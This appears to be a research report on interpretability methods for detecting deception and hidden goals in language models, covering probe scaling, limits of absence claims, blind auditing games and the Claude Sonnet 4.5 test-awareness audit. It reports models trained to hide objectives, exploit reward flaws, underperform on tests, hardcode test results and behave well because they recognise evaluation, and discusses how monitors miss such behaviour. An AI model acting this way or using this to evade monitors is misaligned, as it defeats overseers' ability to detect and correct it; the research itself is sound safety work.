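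| Parameters | TruthfulQA, reading | TruthfulQA, asking | Other tests, reading | Other tests, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 57.4% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| 13 billion | 52.3% | 50.3% | 68.4% | 62.0% |
| 70 billion | 68.5% | 59.2% | 76.4% | 67.7% |

On the five other tests, the advantage of reading over asking grew from 2.8 percentage points to 6.4 and then 8.7. On TruthfulQA, it went from 25 points to 2 and then 9. Much of the drop in reading accuracy at 13 billion parameters came from the choice of layer. When the best layer for each model was chosen in hindsight, average reading accuracy was 59.1%, 58.6% and 69.7%. Truth was therefore about as readable in the 13-billion model as in the 7-billion one, but using the validation examples to choose a layer often led to the wrong one.

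These models are old, and truth about simple facts is a relatively easy concept. Newer tests cover deception, and their results for small models conflict. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions of those larger models trained for reasoning. Kumar got AUROCs of at least 0.998 on all four Gemma 3 models tested, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

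The difference probably comes from the task. Kumar's honest and deceptive examples had different system prompts, so a probe could tell them apart whether or not the model lied. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly. In the two models Kumar checked, the probe detected these examples as well as it detected real lies. The task is so easy for probes that their scores have no room to improve with model size.

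Kumar also tested the probes on texts rewritten in eight styles, such as pirate talk and formal academic prose. Probes trained only on plain text did worse on these in larger models, and in the 27-billion-parameter model they fell to chance. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4-billion model and 0.983 in the 27-billion one, so the larger model was no longer at a disadvantage. A probe for a larger model may therefore need more varied examples. A language model can easily write these if the researcher knows which kinds of variation to ask for.

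Kumar also trained a probe on one type of deception and tested it on another. The types were instructed false answers, role-play, and answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. Kumar concludes that these types become more separate as models grow. The best evidence is the role-play probe's AUROC on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs, which was 0.80, 0.85, 0.43 and 0.22 as model size increased.

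However, the average over all six pairings rose slightly from 0.53 to 0.55 to 0.58, then fell to 0.42 in the largest model. An AUROC of 0.22 also means the probe ranked most examples backwards, so reversing its direction would give 0.78. The two types of deception were still related in the 27-billion-parameter model, but in the opposite way from what the probe had learned. This is a serious problem for a monitor, because the researcher wouldn't know when to reverse the direction, but it is weak evidence that the types steadily separate as models grow.

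Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry information about deception, by repeatedly finding one and removing it from the activations. They found 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion one. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because a 7-billion DeepSeek model had about as many as the 14-billion Qwen. Activation vectors with more dimensions also have more directions to find.

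This redundancy makes a concept harder to remove, and makes it less likely that a single dictionary feature will represent all of it. It doesn't make the concept harder to read, because one probe can combine all the directions, as Kumar's probes did at every model size.

### Units, circuits and dictionaries

The first attempts to take networks apart looked at single units. If larger models have less need for superposition, their units should be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

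For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the score varied little between models. Participants scored lower on two of the most modern designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model in the study. They did much worse when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit, so the 80% overstates how well they understood these units.

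GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model Olah had found relatively clear. The study therefore began at a point where, on his account, interpretability was already recovering, and it found no further improvement. It couldn't test for the dip because it included no model as weak as AlexNet. It also couldn't detect crisp concepts that were spread over many units, as they would be under superposition.

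*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for four simple tasks, including the task with Mary and John, in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest set of connections found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The same algorithms and types of attention head tended to recur across model sizes, and important heads appeared after similar amounts of training. But the circuits in larger models had more components.

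All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks, so the extra components weren't needed for better performance. A circuit from a small model can suggest what to look for in a large one, which saves some time forming hypotheses, but testing them takes longer because the large model has more parts. In Chinchilla, which is 25 times larger than the largest of these models, Lieberum and colleagues could still find the important heads but only partly explain them.

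Some of the growth may come from the search method. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG because slower methods needed too much compute, and even so they left out the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Makou and colleagues later found that EAP-IG often misses essential connections in all but the smallest Pythia models. If it ranks connections less accurately in larger models, the search has to keep more of them to reach 80%. A larger circuit may still be a smaller share of its model, since the 410-million-parameter model has about 60 times as many connections as the 70-million-parameter one.

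Larger models seem harder to interpret with dictionaries. In the Qwen3 comparison by Koriagin and colleagues, the share of variance the dictionary explained fell from 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter one. However, they were testing whether training repeatedly on a limited set of a model's activations also works for models other than Llama, and they gave every model a dictionary of 32k features. The 8-billion model's activations have twice as many dimensions as the 1.7-billion model's, so its dictionary had half as many features per dimension.

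In their other results, going from 32k to 64k features on Llama-3.1 8B raised explained variance by 0.022. If Qwen behaves similarly, doubling the larger model's features would close less than half of the 0.053 gap. Every Qwen dictionary also used only 32 active features per token, and allowing more raises explained variance. Explained variance also varies by layer, from 0.681 to 0.713 across three layers of Llama.

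With one training run for each model, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from these other influences, but it agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need more features for the same reconstruction error. A dictionary of fixed size therefore probably describes less of a larger model. Explained variance doesn't measure whether the dictionary's features are also harder to understand.

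### Models trained to be interpretable

The models discussed so far were not trained to be interpretable. Guide Labs, which sells models designed for interpretability, claims that larger models are easier to interpret when interpretability is one of the training goals. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents the results as contradicting the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

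The company labels its training text with a fixed library of more than 33,000 human concepts. Just before the output, a special module splits the model's internal state into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* contains the labelled concepts, *u* contains other concepts that the model learns without labels, and *ε* is whatever remains. The last step from *h* to the score for each possible next token is linear, so each score is exactly the sum of the contributions from *k*, *u* and *ε*. During training, the model learns to predict text, to detect the labelled concepts, and to keep *k* and *u* from duplicating each other.

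Guide Labs used four measures: the error in detecting labelled concepts, the overlap between *k* and *u*, the share of each prediction that goes through concepts instead of *ε*, and how well each concept's direction matches its human label. To check the last one, the company looks at which words the direction makes more likely. It trained models over three orders of magnitude of compute and fitted each measure with

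measure = *e* ± (*A P*^−α + *B T*^−β),

where *P* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of training tokens, and *e* is the value the measure approaches as both grow.

All four measures improved with compute. Detection and separation depended mostly on the number of parameters, while the match with human labels depended mostly on the amount of training data. The formula explained 62–94% of the variation between models, compared with 49–75% for a formula that used only total compute. When the company trained an eight-billion-parameter model, three of the measures were close to predictions based on much smaller models, and the fourth was better than predicted.

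There is reason to be sceptical of these results, because the company chose the measures and trained its models to do well on them. Detection error and overlap are close to quantities that training directly reduces, and larger models usually do better on whatever they are trained for. The share of predictions that goes through concepts includes discovered concepts, so it could rise without people understanding more of the model. The match with human labels is the most informative measure, and it improved mainly with data.

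The results are still useful evidence that the method doesn't break down at sizes up to eight billion parameters. They don't imply anything about ordinary models such as Llama or Gemma, because Guide Labs itself attributes the trend to its training method.

### Why there is no single trend

| Measure | As models grow | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|
| Reading truth from simple statements | improves, with one dip | 7 to 70 billion |
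| Detecting deceptive arguments | improves | 1.5 to 14 billion |
| Detecting deception in unfamiliar styles | worsens with plain training text; about the same with varied text | 1 to 27 billion |
| Number of directions that carry deception | rises | 3 to 14 billion |
| Interpreting single units in image models | flat or slightly worse | 6.8 to 89 million |
| Algorithm of a circuit | mostly stays the same | 70 million to 2.8 billion |
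| Number of components in a circuit | rises | 70 million to 2.8 billion |
| Variance explained by a dictionary of fixed size | falls | 1.7 to 8 billion |
| Guide Labs' four measures | improve | up to 8 billion |

These results are compatible because they come from measuring different things. In ordinary models, the measures that improve with size mostly concern how clearly a model represents one chosen concept, while those that get worse mostly concern how many parts a researcher has to list or check. Larger models would show both trends if they represented more concepts and represented each one more clearly, as the interference formula suggests.

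The answer also depends on whether we measure the total amount people understand about a model or the fraction. Researchers can explain nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. One commenter in the thread about Olah's curve suggested that people might understand more of a larger model's abilities in total, even as they understand a smaller fraction of them.

The gap between the work needed for top-down and bottom-up interpretability therefore probably widens somewhat with model size if coverage has to stay the same. A truth probe seems to need no more examples in a larger model, though a deception probe may need more varied ones. A dictionary for a larger model needs more features to describe the same share of the activations, and each circuit has more parts to check. Researchers can partly avoid this extra work if they want only one direction, but not if they want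 a full inventory.

None of these comparisons tests the last part of Olah's conjecture, that concepts become alien. The largest model they include has 70 billion parameters, and every test of concept reading used a concept people already had. A model could represent the truth of statements about cities along one clean direction and still do its most important reasoning with concepts nobody has named.

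## Whether a reading that finds nothing shows that nothing is there

A developer deciding whether to release a model would most like to know that it has no hidden goal. This is an absence claim, which says that the model doesn't represent some concept or doesn't perform some computation. Absence is harder to establish than presence. If a probe reliably separates honest from dishonest examples that it wasn't fitted on, the activations must contain something that distinguishes them. But a probe can fail for several reasons, only one of which is that the concept is missing.

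A reading may find nothing because the researcher read the wrong layer. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, the idea of a reward system appeared only in descriptions of activations from just before the model's midpoint. Her training examples may also be too few, or too unlike the cases that matter. In the largest model, Kumar's role-play probe ranked most examples of another kind of deception backwards, although the two kinds were clearly related.

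The model may also encode a concept nonlinearly. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1, and the model treats a conversation as deceptive when their signs differ. The activations then lie at the four corners of a square, with the deceptive ones at opposite corners. The activation completely determines whether the model treats the conversation as deceptive, but if all four corners are equally common, the difference in means is zero and no linear probe can classify more than three of the corners correctly.

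Finally, a reading covers only the texts the researcher ran the model on. If a goal becomes active only in situations she didn't try, even a perfect probe will miss it.

### Presence and use

A small neural network can classify all four corners of the square, so using one as the probe would remove one source of failure. But success would be less informative, because activations contain much information about the words in a text, and a powerful probe can compute many properties from those words by itself. Even linear probes have a version of this problem. Olah (2023) notes in *Interpretability Dreams* that a linear probe can find a "dog detector" in a layer before the network has one, presumably by adding up signs such as fur and ears.

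Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. Take a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build its control task in two steps. The researcher first assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as a pronoun. She then relabels the whole dataset with these tags and trains the same kind of probe on it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that learns them must be memorizing words. The measure is

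selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that on this task linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. Using a simple probe therefore makes a positive result more credible, but simple probes miss nonlinear codes, so a negative result is weaker evidence that the information is absent.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by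 an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

The method assumes that activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe got 74.48% on randomly assigned word tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. An activation usually identifies its word, and the word determines the random tag, so the activation may supply much of the answer. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the property is absent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that researchers can't tell what a probe has used.

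Control tasks also leave open whether the model uses the information. A removal test addresses this. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h·w*)*w*

and lets the model continue. The new activation has no component along *w*. If the model then does worse at a task that depends on the concept, it was probably using that direction. Elazar and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 under the name amnesic probing, removing one direction after another until a linear probe can no longer find the property. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for the general damage.

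A removal test can support a claim that the model uses a concept, but its negative results are ambiguous too. Boxo and colleagues found nearly 100 directions carrying information about deception in a 14-billion-parameter model, so removing one of them might change nothing even if the model uses that information. The model may also compensate, as GPT-2 small did when backup heads took over from heads that researchers had disabled.

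### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and tests it with a probe. The probe detects 95% of hidden goals and raises a false alarm on 1% of models without one. It finds nothing. If *p* is the prior probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that the model has a hidden goal anyway is

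*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.891) ≈ 0.6%.

The 95% detection rate comes from goals that researchers already knew about, usually because they had trained them into a model. If this model's goal takes a form that the probe detects only half the time, the probability after a negative result is about 5%, almost ten times as high. The table also shows the probability after a positive result.

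| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a hidden goal if the probe finds nothing | Probability if the probe finds something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.3% | 85% |

The reliability of a positive result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, while the reliability of a negative one depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which is much harder to measure. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the probe on many cases that they believe to be harmless. To estimate the detection rate, they need verified harmful examples that resemble the cases they haven't seen.

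Even without a change of form, a small test set leaves the detection rate uncertain. A probe that catches 45 of 50 known cases could plausibly have a detection rate from about 79% to 96%, so the probability of a hidden goal after a negative result would be between 2.3% and 0.4%. A change of form can be a far more serious problem. The deception probe that did well on instructed lies performed close to chance on trained secrets.

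Running more probes helps only if they miss different things. Suppose one in five hidden goals takes a form that every available probe misses, and each probe independently detects 95% of the rest. After one negative result, the probability of a hidden goal is 2.6%. After ten, it is still 2.4%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the form that every probe misses. Meanwhile, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 1% to about 10%. A model's representations can also change under pressure from a monitor, so a once-accurate detection rate may become inaccurate.

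### Looking through the parts

Some supporters of dictionaries hoped that an approach called enumerative safety would let them do without the detection rate. If a dictionary listed every feature in a model, each with a correct label, researchers could read the list and confirm that nothing on it was dangerous.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that the features a user wants are often missing from a dictionary, so searching one is another test with a detection rate. If a search finds a hidden goal's features 40% of the time and raises false alarms at the same 1% rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the goal is there only from 10% to 6.3%. A negative result from the probe with 95% detection is better evidence, despite the probe's problems.

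A dictionary also leaves a remainder, the difference between the real activation and the dictionary's copy of it. A researcher could train a probe on the remainder to look for signs of deception, but if the probe found nothing, she would again need to know its detection rate.

The usual measures may make the remainder look less important than it is. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the same change in a model's predictions probably corresponds to far more destroyed structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. In his hypothetical example, destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its predictions very much, because the other 5% could still get many common tokens roughly right. Losing the same share of GPT-2's circuits could change its predictions much more. So a copy that preserves nearly all of a large model's average performance could still omit much of the model's structure. Bushnaq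 also doubts that the features a model uses have to form a dictionary of its activations. If they don't, even a perfect copy wouldn't guarantee a complete list of those features.

A circuit has a narrower scope, because researchers find it for one behaviour on one set of inputs. A complete explanation of how a model closes quotation marks provides no evidence about what it does when asked to audit a company's accounts. In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asked whether researchers might cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still have no explanation that holds everywhere. If so, they could claim that something is absent from the model only after checking every region and showing that the regions left nothing out.

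### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

A claim that something is absent also depends on explaining each circuit correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a demanding test of such explanations. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what information each carries. This explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable, and she swaps them to see whether they are.

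In one explanation of the quotation-mark circuit, for example, a certain neuron carries only the type of mark, single or double. If so, its activation on one text should work just as well on any other text that opens with the same type of mark. To test this, a researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a randomly chosen text of that kind. She does the same for the other parts of the circuit, each time choosing a text that matches the original on whatever the part supposedly represents. For parts that supposedly don't matter, she uses activations from random texts. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform as well as before, so a drop in performance means that some part was carrying information the explanation left out.

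Most circuit studies use a weaker test, which sets everything outside the circuit to its average value. This checks whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, but not whether its parts do what the researchers think. Leo Gao writes that the team behind the sparse code models used this kind of test, with averages taken over the whole range of training text. That is stricter than averaging over the task's own examples, but weaker than full causal scrubbing. He adds that the strongest measures researchers can devise still give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero", so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones.

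Passing full causal scrubbing wouldn't show that nothing is there either, because the score is an average over sampled texts. Suppose the explanation fails on only one text in a million, which might well be how rarely a hidden goal appears. That failure would hardly affect the average, and a researcher would need about three million random texts for a 95% chance of including even one such case.

### Several explanations for one network

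Two incompatible explanations of what a network computes can also pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The team tested two strategies that correspond roughly to bottom-up and top-down work. In the first, they listed the network's subnetworks, kept those that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for ways to read their neurons as logic gates. A reading counts as consistent if running the network and then translating its activations into gate values gives the same result as translating first and then running the gates. In the second, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons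 that could implement its steps. They changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output.

Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and a single subnetwork had several consistent interpretations. The team tested only two candidate algorithms in this example, and each matched the network perfectly under intervention in more than one place. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that even complete evidence doesn't determine which explanation is right.

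This undermines absence claims because algorithms that fit a network equally well can include different steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", which includes a step for "A and B", or as "A without B, or B without A", which doesn't. If both algorithms fit the network equally well, the tests can't settle whether it computes "A and B". If the step in question were instead "this is a chance to deceive the user", a researcher who found only the second explanation would conclude without justification that the step was absent.

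Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One option is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. That seems reasonable for repairing a known fault, where any explanation that leads to a working repair will do. It is less helpful for claims that a particular step is absent.

More tests can sometimes distinguish between competing explanations. Neel Nanda gives an example in an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model gave train directions to match. The edit might have replaced the old fact, or it might have added a signal for Rome strong enough to drown out the old fact, and either would explain the directions. Later work found that after a sentence about loving the Eiffel Tower, the edited model also named Rome as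 Barack Obama's birthplace. This fits the second explanation much better.

Nanda sees the same problem in attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. A model can appear to have forgotten something when training has only added a signal that suppresses it. Questioning the model doesn't reveal the knowledge, but someone with full control of the model can recover it fairly easily.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids choosing between explanations by testing whether two models share one, without identifying it. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts outside the relevant circuit, then compares their activations. If variants of one model resemble the other model as closely as they resemble their own original, the two models probably work the same way. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, average scores for the task with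 Mary and John were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families.

This could greatly reduce the work of bottom-up interpretability, because researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the result to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A claim that something is absent wouldn't transfer so easily, because the comparison used 200 sentences from a single task, and the larger model could have additional computations that those sentences never trigger.

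### Proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They studied transformers with one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward block and about 8,300 parameters each. Each model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The team trained 151 models from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

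The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impractical. If the model read five numbers instead of four, the proof would take 80 times as much compute. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10⁵¹⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens.

To shorten the proof, the team used what they had learned about how the models work. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The team also proved from the model's structure that if the model is right on certain simple sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the more varied sequences built from them. The number of cases the proof has to check then grows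 with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations. For example, in the matrix that determines attention, one component is about 620 times as large as the next, so a proof can use that component and treat the rest as error. To keep the result valid for every input, the proof must assume that the error takes its most harmful value. The table shows some of the results, with the proven accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

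| Proof | Approximate FLOP | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check simple sequences (cubic) | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation (sub-cubic) | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same without one trick for bounding sums | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
| Approximate both the attention matrix and the direct path from input to output | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than running every input and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces compute by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row. The bound falls because shorter proofs rely more on the explanation, which isn't fully faithful to the model.

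Researchers can therefore also use proofs to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for models whose attention matrix was closer to a single component. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however it was found. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher minimum with less computation.

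The main obstacle is noise. The team approximated each of the three matrices behind the attention pattern separately, and each error was small. But when they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If the worst-case error doubled at every layer, it would be about four billion times larger after 32 layers.

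A proof of this kind does support a claim that something is absent, because it limits the share of inputs on which the model can fail. For hidden goals, that limit may be too high to help. The cubic proof leaves room for mistakes on about 790,000 of the possible sequences, while the models make about 13,000 on average. A behaviour that appears on a few chosen inputs would fit easily within either number. The method also needs a formal definition of failure, which exists for "output the largest number" but which nobody has written for "don't deceive the user".

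The studies that come closest to a complete account of a model have used very small ones.

| Method | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listing candidate explanations (Méloux and colleagues) | six hidden neurons | many perfect but incompatible explanations |
| Full explanation (ARC) | 32 parameters; attempt failed at 432 | more or less full understanding of the smaller one |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | about 8,300 parameters | guaranteed minimum accuracy on one task |
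| Comparing two models' explanations | up to about 2.9 billion parameters | likely match on one task |
| Circuit analysis (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters | partial explanation of one task |

The figure for compact proofs dates from 2024, and *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later studies that use the method.

### How much certainty to ask for

The commenter on Gao's essay who doubts that full understanding is attainable thinks no person could hold all the detail a model absorbs from the world. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because a perfect answer still has to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter used to be more hopeful about the more modest goal of a good informal argument, but self-repair and similar effects have made them doubtful. The commenter also asks how such an argument would differ from the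 less ambitious approaches.

This objection is most damaging to claims that something is absent. A researcher needs only one good experiment to show that a model uses a certain direction when it refuses a request, but she has to account for every part of the model to show that none of them pursues a hidden goal. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects and expects many of them to carry over better to future systems that differ greatly from today's.

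Wiblin raised a similar worry with Nanda, that even if researchers understood 90% of what happens in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or the last 1%. A new model might also deceive in a way that leaves different signs from those in models already studied. Nanda didn't dispute this. He doesn't think people should expect that kind of certainty from any field of safety, but he considers a tool that finds deceptive models with medium reliability "incredibly helpful", as long as nobody relies on it alone.

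In the earlier example, a test that detects only half of hidden goals still reduces a 10% risk to about 5% when it finds nothing. A second test of the same quality that also finds nothing reduces the risk to under 3%, if the two fail independently. Two linear probes trained on the same examples probably wouldn't fail independently, since both could miss a goal that took an unfamiliar form. A probe and a circuit study are more likely to miss different things. A method that takes more resources can therefore be worth using alongside one that takes fewer, even if it can't establish absence by itself.

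Gao makes a different case for deeper understanding. He compares it to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows a program's internal state as it runs, instead of adding print statements one at a time. Each print statement gives the programmer a few bits of information and can mislead her. With a debugger, she may notice at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. In interpretability, the assumption that most needs checking is often that a hidden goal would look like the examples used to test the probe. A circuit study that found an unfamiliar form of deception would give researchers new examples for measuring the probe's detection rate.

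## Audits and deployed monitors

Researchers choose the concept in advance in a benchmark comparison, but an auditor has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. The auditor usually has limited time and a choice of tools, many of which don't use the model's internals. Evidence on how well interpretability works under these conditions comes from staged audits, the checks developers run before releasing a model, and monitors that read a model's activations while the public uses it.

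### Blind audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier blind audits, or "auditing games". In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this objective, and three of four human teams found the objective. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

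Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game is difficult to repeat because people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and made four models for each behaviour. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model learned to hide the behaviour by imitating evasive answers, and the other was also penalised for confessing.

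The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Batches in which the model writes the user's messages | no | 53.2% |
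| Batches of answers whose first words are supplied | no | 51.6% |
| None | no | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. The same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself, so most of the gain came from automating the search.

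SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. Top-down tools had mixed results. Steering with a contrastive honesty direction made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads. The best activation-based tools were activation oracles and a steering direction derived from confessions, each of which beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Sometimes the SAE found good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. One of its active features represented the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. On a model biased against AI regulation, SAE features raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and batches of supplied first words to 15. A more capable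 agent might get more out of the SAE, but the SAE would have to outperform tools that already work here with the current agent.

The agent's writing had the same limit with every tool, but the tools need different amounts of compute. With answers capped at 128 tokens, generating a batch of 100 takes at most 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on a 70-billion-parameter model. Running the model on the SAE tool's 50 prompts takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP if they average 100 tokens, less than half as much, but somebody has to train the SAE first. The oracle answers the same question five times at every token. If a question and its answer total 50 tokens, this takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the batch, on top of the 90 GPU-hours that Karvonen and colleagues needed to train an oracle for this model. The SAE and oracle tools also took more researcher time. Their raw output was too long and noisy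 for the agent, so the team had to develop several stages of filtering.

The results depended heavily on how each model had acquired its behaviour. On models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the penalty, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models would most resemble one that acquired a hidden goal naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think all of them may be unrealistically easy to audit, because narrow training of this kind changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations.

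The scoring is also generous because it doesn't penalise the agent for wrong guesses, while a developer would have to investigate all ten guesses. The benchmark therefore estimates how often a tool finds a hidden behaviour, but not how often it would falsely indicate one in a model that has none.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best-known pre-release audit to use interpretability is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). The company gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but it said the situation looked like a test in more than 80% of the scenarios, so it might have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

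To find out, the team collected 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrastive reading, each from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The team then pushed the model's activations away from each direction at every token while the model worked through the scenarios.

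Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested significantly less often when any of the 14 directions was suppressed. Its rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. The figure of about 8% that people usually remember is therefore the highest of 14 results. Taken alone, 8 misaligned actions in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and picking the highest result tends to exaggerate the effect. But suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect probably wasn't just general damage to the model.

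The effect of suppressing the directions also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned the test every time and never misbehaved. Suppressing the directions raised its rate of misaligned actions to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero even with the directions suppressed. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests, but that it had also improved in other ways.

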